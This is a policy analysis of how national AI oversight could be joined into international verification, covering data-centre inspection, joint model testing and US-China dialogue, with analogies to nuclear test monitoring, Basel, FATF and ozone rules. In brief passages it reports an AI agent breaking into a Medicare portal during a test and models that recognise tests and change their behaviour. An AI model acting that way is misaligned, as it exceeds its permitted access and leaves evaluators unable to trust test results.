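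Gan took several inputs from a fictional scenario and assumed others, so the months are not forecasts. Still, based on the model, governments that learn at home how to inspect data centres more cheaply may be able to keep an agreement going for longer.

### What carries over from national experience

Trained inspectors are the easiest part of a national system to reuse between rival states. Someone who has checked registers in domestic data centres knows where chips are likely to be, which records should agree and whether an excuse for a missing server is plausible. The same person can help when foreign inspectors visit, because the host needs staff who know what the visitors must see and which secrets to protect.

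Tested procedures can also work between rival states, if the test includes a serious attempt to cheat. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors used a detector that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts could check such measurements against objective standards, and that no comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Chip counts and repeated computations are more like the missile measurements because two inspectors can compare their results.

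A government can practise both at home. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes followed by attempts to break the system, possibly by intelligence agencies. These agencies would be a much better stand-in for a rival state than a company that wants to keep its licence. The government would learn how long an inspection takes, how often it fails and which parts need another check.

Officials also learn from national monitoring what normal activity looks like, which reduces false alarms. Suppose A has 200 large data centres and one is hiding a banned run. B has a check that detects a violation half the time but also wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. The check would produce about ten false alarms, and about one alarm in 21 would be correct. If better knowledge of ordinary workloads cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, there would be about two false alarms, and roughly one alarm in five would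 be correct. B could then request inspections without being wrong nearly every time.

Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. National regulators could collect that data from their own data centres without waiting for a treaty. But normal activity in one country may look unusual in another, since a Chinese data centre using Huawei chips may draw power differently from an American one using Nvidia chips. B would eventually need examples from A's sites, and a way to know that A had not chosen them to make a banned run look ordinary.

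## How national systems can be joined step by step

A government that wants data from a rival's data centres, or test results from an ally, needs the other government to share them. Six kinds of arrangement can join national systems, ranging from talks between governments, which require the least of a state, to inspections, which require the most.

| Link | What a state gives up | What it learns |
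|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and incident reports | Some freedom to define harm in its own way, and silence about embarrassing failures | What went wrong abroad, in terms it can compare |
| Joint tests | Some of its test methods | Whether foreign testers get the same answers |
| Mutual recognition | The chance to check every foreign model itself | Results for models it had no means to test |
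| Peer review of regulators | Privacy about weak laws and understaffed agencies | Whether a partner's regulator does what the law says |
| Trade conditions | Some trade, and the freedom to buy from anyone | Little directly, but partners gain a reason to open up |
| Inspection by a common body | Control over who enters its data centres | Evidence that does not come from the other government |

States can take these steps out of order. Two allies might accept each other's test results before they agree on what counts as an incident, and a treaty-first design goes almost straight to inspection. In a bottom-up design, though, the early steps prepare for the later ones. A government will more readily accept a foreign institute's results if the two have already tested the same model and got matching results.

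### Shared words and incident reports

The definitions described earlier show why a shared vocabulary is the first step. The Medicare breach would count as an incident for the American agencies but probably not for California, so two officials could report very different totals for the same year.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest thing to a common vocabulary. It draws on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. Officials can use it to discuss the same risks in the same terms, but it does not require anyone to report anything.

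Some governments tried to go further in Paris on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron brought together leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository, and improve early warning of serious incidents. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down.

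Six states signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Canadian prime minister's office published the list, which NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reproduces along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Global News also counts Japan among the supporters, but Japan is not on that list. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

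Three leading American companies made promises alongside foreign governments, but the American government had not joined them in doing so. Its absence limits some of the promises. For example, an OpenAI employee in San Francisco who used a new French whistleblower channel would probably still depend on American law for protection against being fired.

The call is also voluntary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué includes no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

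OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach, which gives his objection some force. The company has now promised better early warning, but Australia is not a signatory, and no regulator can fine OpenAI for breaking the promise. The pledge may still do some good, because it is public and the company's critics can point to it.

Declarations are also a poor guide to what a state will support later. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed a broad statement calling for stronger international cooperation on AI governance, while the United States and Britain refused (Katz (2025), *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). But China had not signed the more specific statement of 2026.

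### What joint tests can establish

In a joint test, institutes in several countries test the same model and compare their results. The main group running joint tests is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which governments set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States), according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and China is not one of them.

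In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Meta had published the model's weights, so the testers needed nobody's permission and saw no company secrets. That made it a good place to begin, though it was much easier than testing an unreleased model. NIST reported that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. A second exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

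Small differences in method matter once a rule depends on a test score. Suppose two institutes each write 600 chemistry questions, as many as the DualChem test has, and the same model answers 67% correctly in one country and 60% in the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5.5 percentage points, so the institutes probably wrote questions of different difficulty or set the model up differently. If an agreement restricted models that scored above 65%, this model would be restricted in one country but not in the other.

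The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on such problems. They showed each other their evaluation tools, discussed the difficulty of testing agents and completed their first guidance on best practice. The Paris call's signatories want to use this work for their evaluation framework, but the two groups only partly overlap. Canada and France are members of the network, Finland and the Netherlands are represented only through the EU, and Bahrain and Norway are outside it.

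Even when institutes agree on a result, it may be wrong, because they could all be running the same flawed test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary more when testers move from a single model to several agents working together. According to the International AI Safety Report, some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour.

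### How Britain lost its access for two weeks

Countries can work together on unreleased models only if the developer grants access, and someone else may be able to block it. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test advanced AI together (Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*). Anthropic then let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the institute shared the result with its American counterpart (SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). At that point the US government was learning about an American company's model through Britain's access to it.

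In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the British institute new models before release. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relies on British and American press reports, says officials argued that the United States should test the systems first because their developers were American. The companies reportedly did not object. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1.

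Accounts of the request differ slightly. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV Profit published as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, says the companies were asked to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure. If so, the British could have tested the models eventually, though perhaps too late to influence a release.

The White House dropped the request after about two weeks. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed the Telegraph's report on 12 October, and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the restored access the same day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, but Narayan credited a summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

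The companies gave way to a request from their own government, and none of these reports describes a fault in the British tests. A smaller country that relied on British results would have lost them too, despite having no part in the dispute.

A British law requiring tests before sale would have made the access harder to withdraw. The companies would then have had to choose between pleasing the US government and selling to British customers, and some might still have chosen the US government. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

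### Accepting another regulator's word

British officials had earlier been preparing a law on frontier AI. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a meeting of experts, considers how that law could reach developers abroad. It recommends that Britain cover foreign companies without trying to supervise everything they do.

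One way to extend British rules abroad is through what Caputo and colleagues call a "London Effect". If complying with a British rule costs less than leaving the British market or building a separate product for it, a foreign company may follow the rule everywhere. Other governments may also copy a law that works well. Caputo and colleagues think both effects can change conduct abroad without raising the harder legal questions of regulating foreigners directly.

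In other cases, British regulators would accept credible assurances from foreign regulators where they could, a form of mutual recognition. Britain would keep emergency powers to act against companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Caputo and colleagues also want the British institute to offer free tests and safety certificates to developers who publish their models' weights. This offer could attract developers who have little to fear from a British fine because anyone can download their models without buying anything in Britain.

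This design needs foreign regulators who can give credible assurances, and Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no state can create such a system alone. In late 2026, few such assurances were available. CAISI could not guarantee that every American developer had been through a test, and a Chinese approval would provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The EU could offer more, but the AI Office's enforcement powers were only a few months old. Mutual recognition therefore has to wait until there are national systems worth recognising, which is a good reason to build them first.

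If ten countries accept each other's approvals, they also create a new weakness, because a developer can apply to the most lenient of them. Ball proposes a commission to police private auditors, but states have no equivalent, so they would need another way to find out which of their partners had become lax.

### Certifying states and attaching trade to the certificate

In peer review, outsiders examine a state's laws, staff and record of enforcement, as governments already do with each other's controls on financial crime. If ten countries reviewed one another in pairs, they would have 45 relationships to manage. A common body would need to do only ten reviews, and all the members could use the results.

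*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) builds a full design on this idea. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries' regulatory systems against minimum standards. National regulators would license companies and deal with violations. The organisation would not normally monitor companies directly, but it could do so for a state that asked, so a country with few AI experts could take part without building a large agency.

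A state gives up less under this arrangement than under an international inspectorate, because its companies' secrets stay with its own regulator. Trager and colleagues expect this to make the arrangement easier for the United States and other countries with frontier developers to accept. They also think a domestic regulator could respond to violations faster.

The certificate would control access to markets. Participating states would pass laws banning imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to such jurisdictions. The organisation might require every certified state to have these laws, so a government that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own certificate. Sanctions usually fail because states must cooperate to impose them, but these would apply unless states cooperated to avoid them.

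The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer can recognise an AI chip, but probably can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a banned model to design a car's brakes. Controls on chip exports seem more practical. The ban would also be hard to enforce against large states. Removing the United States' certificate would cut everyone else off from American AI products, which would hurt its partners so much that they might find a reason to renew the certificate.

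Certification also leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues restrict their design to civilian systems because they think arms control would be slower and harder, and they hope civilian rules will later serve as a testing ground for military ones. A state could therefore hold a valid certificate while its defence ministry secretly trained a frontier model.

The design has elements of both orders. States would agree on common standards before anyone was certified, which is top-down, but the monitoring would be national. Trager and colleagues want governments to support domestic regulators while they negotiate, and to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The standards themselves could take longer. A small group of states could start without the rest. This would put some pressure on the others to join, because they would otherwise have to trade under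 rules they had not helped to write.

### From domestic rules to data-centre inspections

Belfield takes a longer route, with more of it inside each country. He expects existing duties to become stricter in stages:

- A company that must give notice of a large training run would later have to show beforehand that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually might need approval, as it would for a rocket launch.
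- A company that must describe its security would later have to meet a set standard. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, which is the level likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.
- The owner of a large data centre would go from registering it to supplying anonymous reports on how its chips are used, and might then have to admit inspectors.
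- A company that must share its safety tests would later need independent ones, and regulators could refuse to let it release a model that failed.

For the usage reports, Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Inspectors would later check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the reports matched what was in the building.

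International cooperation begins when governments run their first tests of frontier models. They then develop the network of institutes and agree on safeguards at a series of AI summits. After that, an International AI Agency would start to monitor whether states comply, and finally there would be trial audits and inspections of data centres. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give states without frontier developers a reason to join.

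Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement to help the agency enforce its safeguards. Governments would put a unique identifier on each advanced chip, keep a register, track changes of ownership and audit a random sample. Countries that did not comply with the safeguards could not import the most advanced chips. This would put pressure on importers such as India or the Gulf states. It would have less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese companies buy more from Huawei.

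By November 2026 governments had completed the first two international steps, at least in outline. Several institutes had tested frontier models, and the network had published its guidance. The third was much less advanced. The Paris call promised a common framework, but nobody had written it yet, and the United States and China had not signed the call. Without agreed safeguards an agency would have nothing to check, so inspections had no legal basis.

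Belfield expected the first institutions to create their own pressure for closing loopholes and harmonising standards. This happened in some places. California and New York passed binding laws, and the EU's enforcement powers took effect. But the American reporting duty he was building on lasted only until January 2025, and the White House interrupted British testing without changing any treaty. Early steps can be as easy to reverse as to take, particularly if they rest on an executive order or a company's consent.

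Trager and colleagues' organisation would examine each country's regulator to find out whether its laws are adequate, its staff competent and its fines enforced. A government that is cheating could pass such a review by showing the reviewer only the honest part of its system. Belfield's agency would send inspectors into data centres, where they would have some chance of catching the cheating, at least at declared sites. Inspectors would also see more of what the state wants to keep secret, so Belfield leaves inspections until last.

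### What the United States and China have agreed

Belfield would build his agency from cooperation among allies, and Trager and colleagues would allow a small group of countries to begin. Neither design starts with an agreement between the United States and China. Those two countries matter most, but so far they have formed only the weakest kinds of link with each other.

The new AI dialogue between the United States and China dates from the Beijing summit of May 2026. China announced it as a formal outcome, but the American government had issued no matching statement by June, according to Asia Society. After the two presidents met again in September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's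 statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference in names is harmless by itself, but officials who want to exchange incident reports will have to agree on terms that are harder to settle.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes a structure for such a channel in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It would have a coordinating group with appointed representatives and, below it, smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The model is an existing agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea. Governments would introduce the parts, including consultation after an incident, in phases.

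That part could be valuable even with very little trust. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. A call from an American official who already knew the company's account would help, especially if Chinese technicians could check part of it against their own logs. The American government could make such a call only if the company had told it about the break-in, and the main federal reporting practices are voluntary.

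Others wanted the dialogue to achieve more. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the two presidents follow the September talks with a joint statement. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, urged both governments to move quickly and described the way heads of AI laboratories in both countries talk about safety as encouraging. But laboratory heads can't commit their governments, and the American ones had been calling for common rules while their president rejected the idea.

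Sheehan's parallel approach, in which each government acts at home and uses talks to see what the other is doing, needs only this sort of channel. A commitment that either side wants to check needs stronger links. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November 2026 by twelve researchers from China and elsewhere, discusses how the two countries might build them. It draws on their past cooperation and considers how general goals can become specific claims that someone can check. "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague for an inspector to check, but evidence could support or refute a claim such as "No training run above 10²⁷ FLOP took place at these sites this year."

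Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest a division between checks by people, checks by mathematical proof, and checks built into chips or data centres. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, another commentary from Tsinghua, Dong outlines what proof could offer. Developers could keep records of which model ran and what it did, in a form that shows any later changes. They could then use cryptography to prove to an outsider that an event took place, without revealing the model's weights or data. A state would therefore give up less, but the proof would not show whether it had another model that it kept out of the records.

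According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already identified verification and shared protocols as suitable subjects for joint research between rivals. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

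Joint research appeals to two governments that distrust each other. Neither would rely on a seal or sensor that the other had designed alone, since it might contain a hidden flaw. If engineers from both countries design it together, each side can look for such flaws. But each side also learns exactly how the device works, which would help a government that later decided to cheat.

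## Technologies where national capacity came before the agreement

In four fields, at least some states could monitor an activity before an international agreement limited it: nuclear testing, bank capital, money laundering and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For nuclear testing, rival governments developed the monitoring tools together. From 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War spent 20 years designing and testing a network to detect nuclear explosions, for a treaty that did not yet exist.

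In each field, it matters what states could already do, when they could do it, and what the agreement reused. It is harder to tell whether national capacity helped bring about the agreement, because the capacity could have come first without making a difference.

### One explosion to learn from

In the 1950s the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether monitoring should come before or after a ban on nuclear tests, much the same choice that AI policy faces now. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the Soviet Union initially wanted the ban first, because it believed inspections without a treaty would only help American spies. The United States wanted monitoring first, because it feared secret tests in a closed society. In 1957 the Soviet government agreed to accept monitoring posts before a treaty, and the following spring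 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts.

The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The Americans sent scientists, with three junior State Department officials to observe, while the Soviet team included a very senior diplomat. Moscow treated the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The 2024 AI talks, also in Geneva, had a similar mismatch.

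The experts generally agreed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and under water. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because the only signal that reaches a distant observer is a seismic wave, and earthquakes produce those too. Only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the American Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT.

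The experts relied on the "first motion" of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should drop first. The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations would be needed to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

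Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, and estimates of how many such events there would be ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The experts could not agree on who would order a visit. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The treaty-first proposals for AI also differ over who would order an inspection.

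Formal negotiations began on 31 October 1958. In January 1959 the American delegate reported that new tests in Nevada, called Hardtack II, showed that the smallest explosion the network could identify was about 20 kilotons, rather than the five the experts had estimated. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, considered the new data much more reliable than the data from Rainier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists put the number at approximately zero.

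Another setback was a calculation by Albert Latter of RAND that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel chaired by the scientist Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet delegates were outraged, and asked why a government that wanted a treaty was paying people to find ways around it.

By early 1963 the two sides were a few inspections a year apart. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three. Even if they had agreed on a number, Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban. That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed instead to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty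 did not mention verification, and each government would rely on its own national technical means.

### Better detection and 1,500 more tests

The failed negotiations helped create the capacity they had lacked. Before 1960 the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. Berkner's panel, set up to respond to the Hardtack data, recommended around $18 million a year, and the government spent it. Much of the new work fell under Project Vela, whose seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. The project built about 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States. Its researchers also found that instruments in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly.

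Each superpower also wanted to know about the other's weapons, with or without a treaty. Their national capacity had little in common with a domestic regulator, since American seismologists were watching Soviet tests rather than licensing American ones. The case therefore supports investing in national technical means more directly than it supports monitoring one's own companies.

The method that solved the problem of telling explosions from earthquakes came too late for the 1963 test ban treaty. Seismologists had tried using the direction of the ground's first motion, up or down, but background noise often hides it. They instead compared waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that spread along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

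Seismologists could first rule out events that were too deep or too far out at sea to be explosions. This removed 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more, and they could identify the rest by comparing seismic waves. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although the network would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

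The United States paid for a large group of seismometers in Norway. According to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute, researchers compared the group's recordings with American and Soviet nuclear test records when the Cold War ended and found that it had detected every test. PRIO's account comes from a summary of a book about the Norwegian site, so a more critical source would help, but the account fits the other evidence.

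Nuclear powers nevertheless carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963, about one a week. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the main obstacle to ending these tests was that several American administrations wanted to keep developing new weapons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of underground tests, is good evidence for this. The American arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his defence secretary then insisted on 150. Seismic stations abroad could readily monitor all three limits, so the choice had little to do with verification. In 1985 the Soviet Union began a 19-month halt in testing and offered to make it permanent if the United States also stopped, but President Reagan declined.

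*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, supports part of their case. It found that networks could detect and identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. The study is not independent confirmation, since van der Vink directed it and Richards sat on its advisory panel. It is also more cautious than they are about evasion, which makes small explosions much harder to monitor with confidence. It concludes that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without first judging how much risk is acceptable, so opponents of a ban could accept all the measurements and still argue that the network was not good enough.

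One technical dispute lasted for years because the treaty that would have settled it was not in force. To estimate an explosion's yield, seismologists convert its magnitude with a formula based on earlier explosions. If m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons, one formula for the Nevada test site is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y,

while for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, it is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

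A seismic magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves. In 1960 the American and Soviet governments were willing to use 4.75 as a limit, without knowing that it would allow American tests four times as large as Soviet ones at these sites. A shared limit on training compute could be just as unequal if one country's developers get more capable models from the same amount of compute.

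The Nevada formula overestimated the yields of Soviet tests, and the US government accused Moscow of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. van der Vink and Paine found the results consistent with Soviet compliance. To correct such errors, the 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of test data that a state's own seismometers could not supply, but only after ratification. The United States did not ratify the treaty for years, so the exchange did not take place until June 1988.

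### A network built before its treaty

In 1973 two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left another meeting of experts in Geneva convinced that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976, and the group met under successive mandates until August 1996. Its task was to design a global network from stations that states already had or planned to build, with data links and centres to analyse the results. American and Soviet experts were both taking part within about a year, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

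The Group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few figures for every signal, such as its arrival time and strength. A country would send the full recording only when another asked for it. This suited the telex links of the 1970s, which carried about 80 bits a second.

The Group then ran three large trials. In 1984 countries exchanged only the routine figures. In 1991 they added full recordings, and up to four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington, and more than 50 countries took part. In all three trials, the experts practised mainly on natural earthquakes, which no government has a reason to hide.

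The push for a complete ban had other causes. In 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material and set off a protest movement in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and declared a moratorium a year later. France stopped testing in April 1992. That September the US Congress suspended American tests and ordered them to end after 1996 unless another country was still testing.

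Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994 and produced a text in 1996. Under the mandate published by the Acronym Institute, the negotiators were to take account of the Group's work. They adopted a seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, close to the 58 and 93 planned for the third trial. The Group asked the Conference on Disarmament to keep the trial running until the new treaty body could take over. By early 2002 the Arlington centre had transferred its software to that body in Vienna, and many of the Group's members continued their work there.

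Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismology was the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring methods, largely because of the Group. He was not a neutral judge, but the transfer of software and staff to Vienna is evidence for his claim. The earlier work probably shortened the negotiations, and it clearly shaped the monitoring system. There is much less evidence that it caused the treaty. Detection had been adequate for more than 20 years, but the negotiations began only once the main nuclear powers were willing to stop testing.

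Good monitoring has not been enough to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to the Federation of American Scientists, only one witness testified specifically about verification, in a closed session, and many senators had already made up their minds. The monitoring network now has about 300 stations of all types, yet in June 2026 the CTBTO, which runs the network, was still preparing for the treaty to take effect (CTBTO, 2026).

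### Two central banks and the Basel accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount, but in the 1980s American and British regulators measured capital differently. The Americans compared it with a bank's total assets. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) explains that the Bank weighted each asset by its risk, using a method it had published in 1980.

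Suppose two banks each have $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. The first has lent everything to companies. The second has lent half to companies and put the rest in very safe assets. The American measure counts all assets equally, so both banks have a capital ratio of 6%. The British measure gives company loans a weight of 100% and the very safe assets a weight of zero, so the first bank has a ratio of 6% and the second 12%. A treaty that required "6% capital" without defining the measure would have meant different things in London and New York.

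The two countries' regulators agreed on a common measure after about three months of talks and published it on 8 January 1987. It used five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and both countries planned to run their old and new rules side by side for a time. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) states the aim of bringing together the rules of all countries with major banking centres. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from a dozen rich countries, agreed on an accord that also weighted assets by risk and set a minimum capital ratio of 8%.

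This is the clearest case of national practice leading to an international agreement. The wider aim was explicit, the Basel accord used the same basic method, and the Bank of England (1988) cited the joint proposal when it explained the Basel plan. A common standard in two major financial centres may also have put pressure on other countries whose banks wanted to operate there. The agreement had other causes besides the British method. In its January 1987 notice, the Bank said it was responding to growing demands from international banks for national rules to converge. The Basel Committee had also been meeting since the mid-1970s, so the regulators already had a forum for their proposal.

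### Money laundering laws before and after FATF

In 1970, the United States began requiring financial institutions to report cash transactions above $10,000 under the Bank Secrecy Act, according to FinCEN's *Significant International AMLCFT Events*. Investigators could use these reports to follow money from crimes. G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to deal with the proceeds of the drug trade. Its Forty Recommendations included duties to identify customers and report transactions, so some American practices became part of an international standard.

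Most countries had less experience with money laundering laws than the United States. *When the FATF comes calling*, an editorial, notes that Canada had no such law in 1988 and added one on 1 January 1989. It attributes the law to the UN's Vienna Convention against drug trafficking, but governments finished that convention only in late December 1988. Canada must have drafted its law before there was a finished treaty to carry out, though the negotiations may have influenced it.

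FATF then helped to spread such laws. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), a country that wanted to join had to have already criminalized money laundering, and had to commit to carrying out the recommendations within about three years. In its introduction to *The Forty Recommendations*, FATF accepted that countries with different legal systems could not all take identical measures.

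FATF members reported on themselves every year and went through "mutual evaluations", in which experts from other members examined a country and wrote a report. FATF completed two rounds between 1992 and 1999. The experts studied each country's controls, while national authorities continued to supervise the banks. Trager and colleagues propose the same division of work for AI.

When FATF began, a few states had useful laws and many had weak ones or none. FATF could copy the useful laws, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the decision to create it. The G7 leaders were worried about drugs and might have acted even without the American reporting system.

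### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. On 17 June 1975, the household products company SC Johnson announced that it had stopped using CFCs as propellants. The company says others in the industry wanted to wait for a longer study.

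American agencies banned most CFC propellants in March 1978. Sweden had adopted a ban that January, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018), though some American accounts place Sweden's ban after the American one. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) describes a phased start. Companies had to stop making the sprays by 15 December 1978 and stop shipping them between states by 15 April 1979. Some medical inhalers, aircraft products and insecticides were exempt.

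Nine years later, in September 1987, more than 20 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

Regulation, science and substitutes all contributed to that result, and they affected one another. Regulation had given the American government experience with CFCs and removed one of their main uses, but the 1978 ban covered only propellants. The EPA expected to decide the following year whether to control refrigerants too, but it set broad limits on production only in August 1988, to carry out the Protocol, so the agreement came before the national rules for the harder part of the problem.

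Atmospheric science explains the timing better. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. This made the problem much more urgent, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause. The strongest field measurements became public just after the signing, so the negotiators acted on incomplete evidence.

The availability of substitutes helps explain which uses governments restricted first. SC Johnson could change its propellants in 1975 because it had other ways to make a spray. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits, which would make research on new chemicals more profitable and also bind its foreign competitors.

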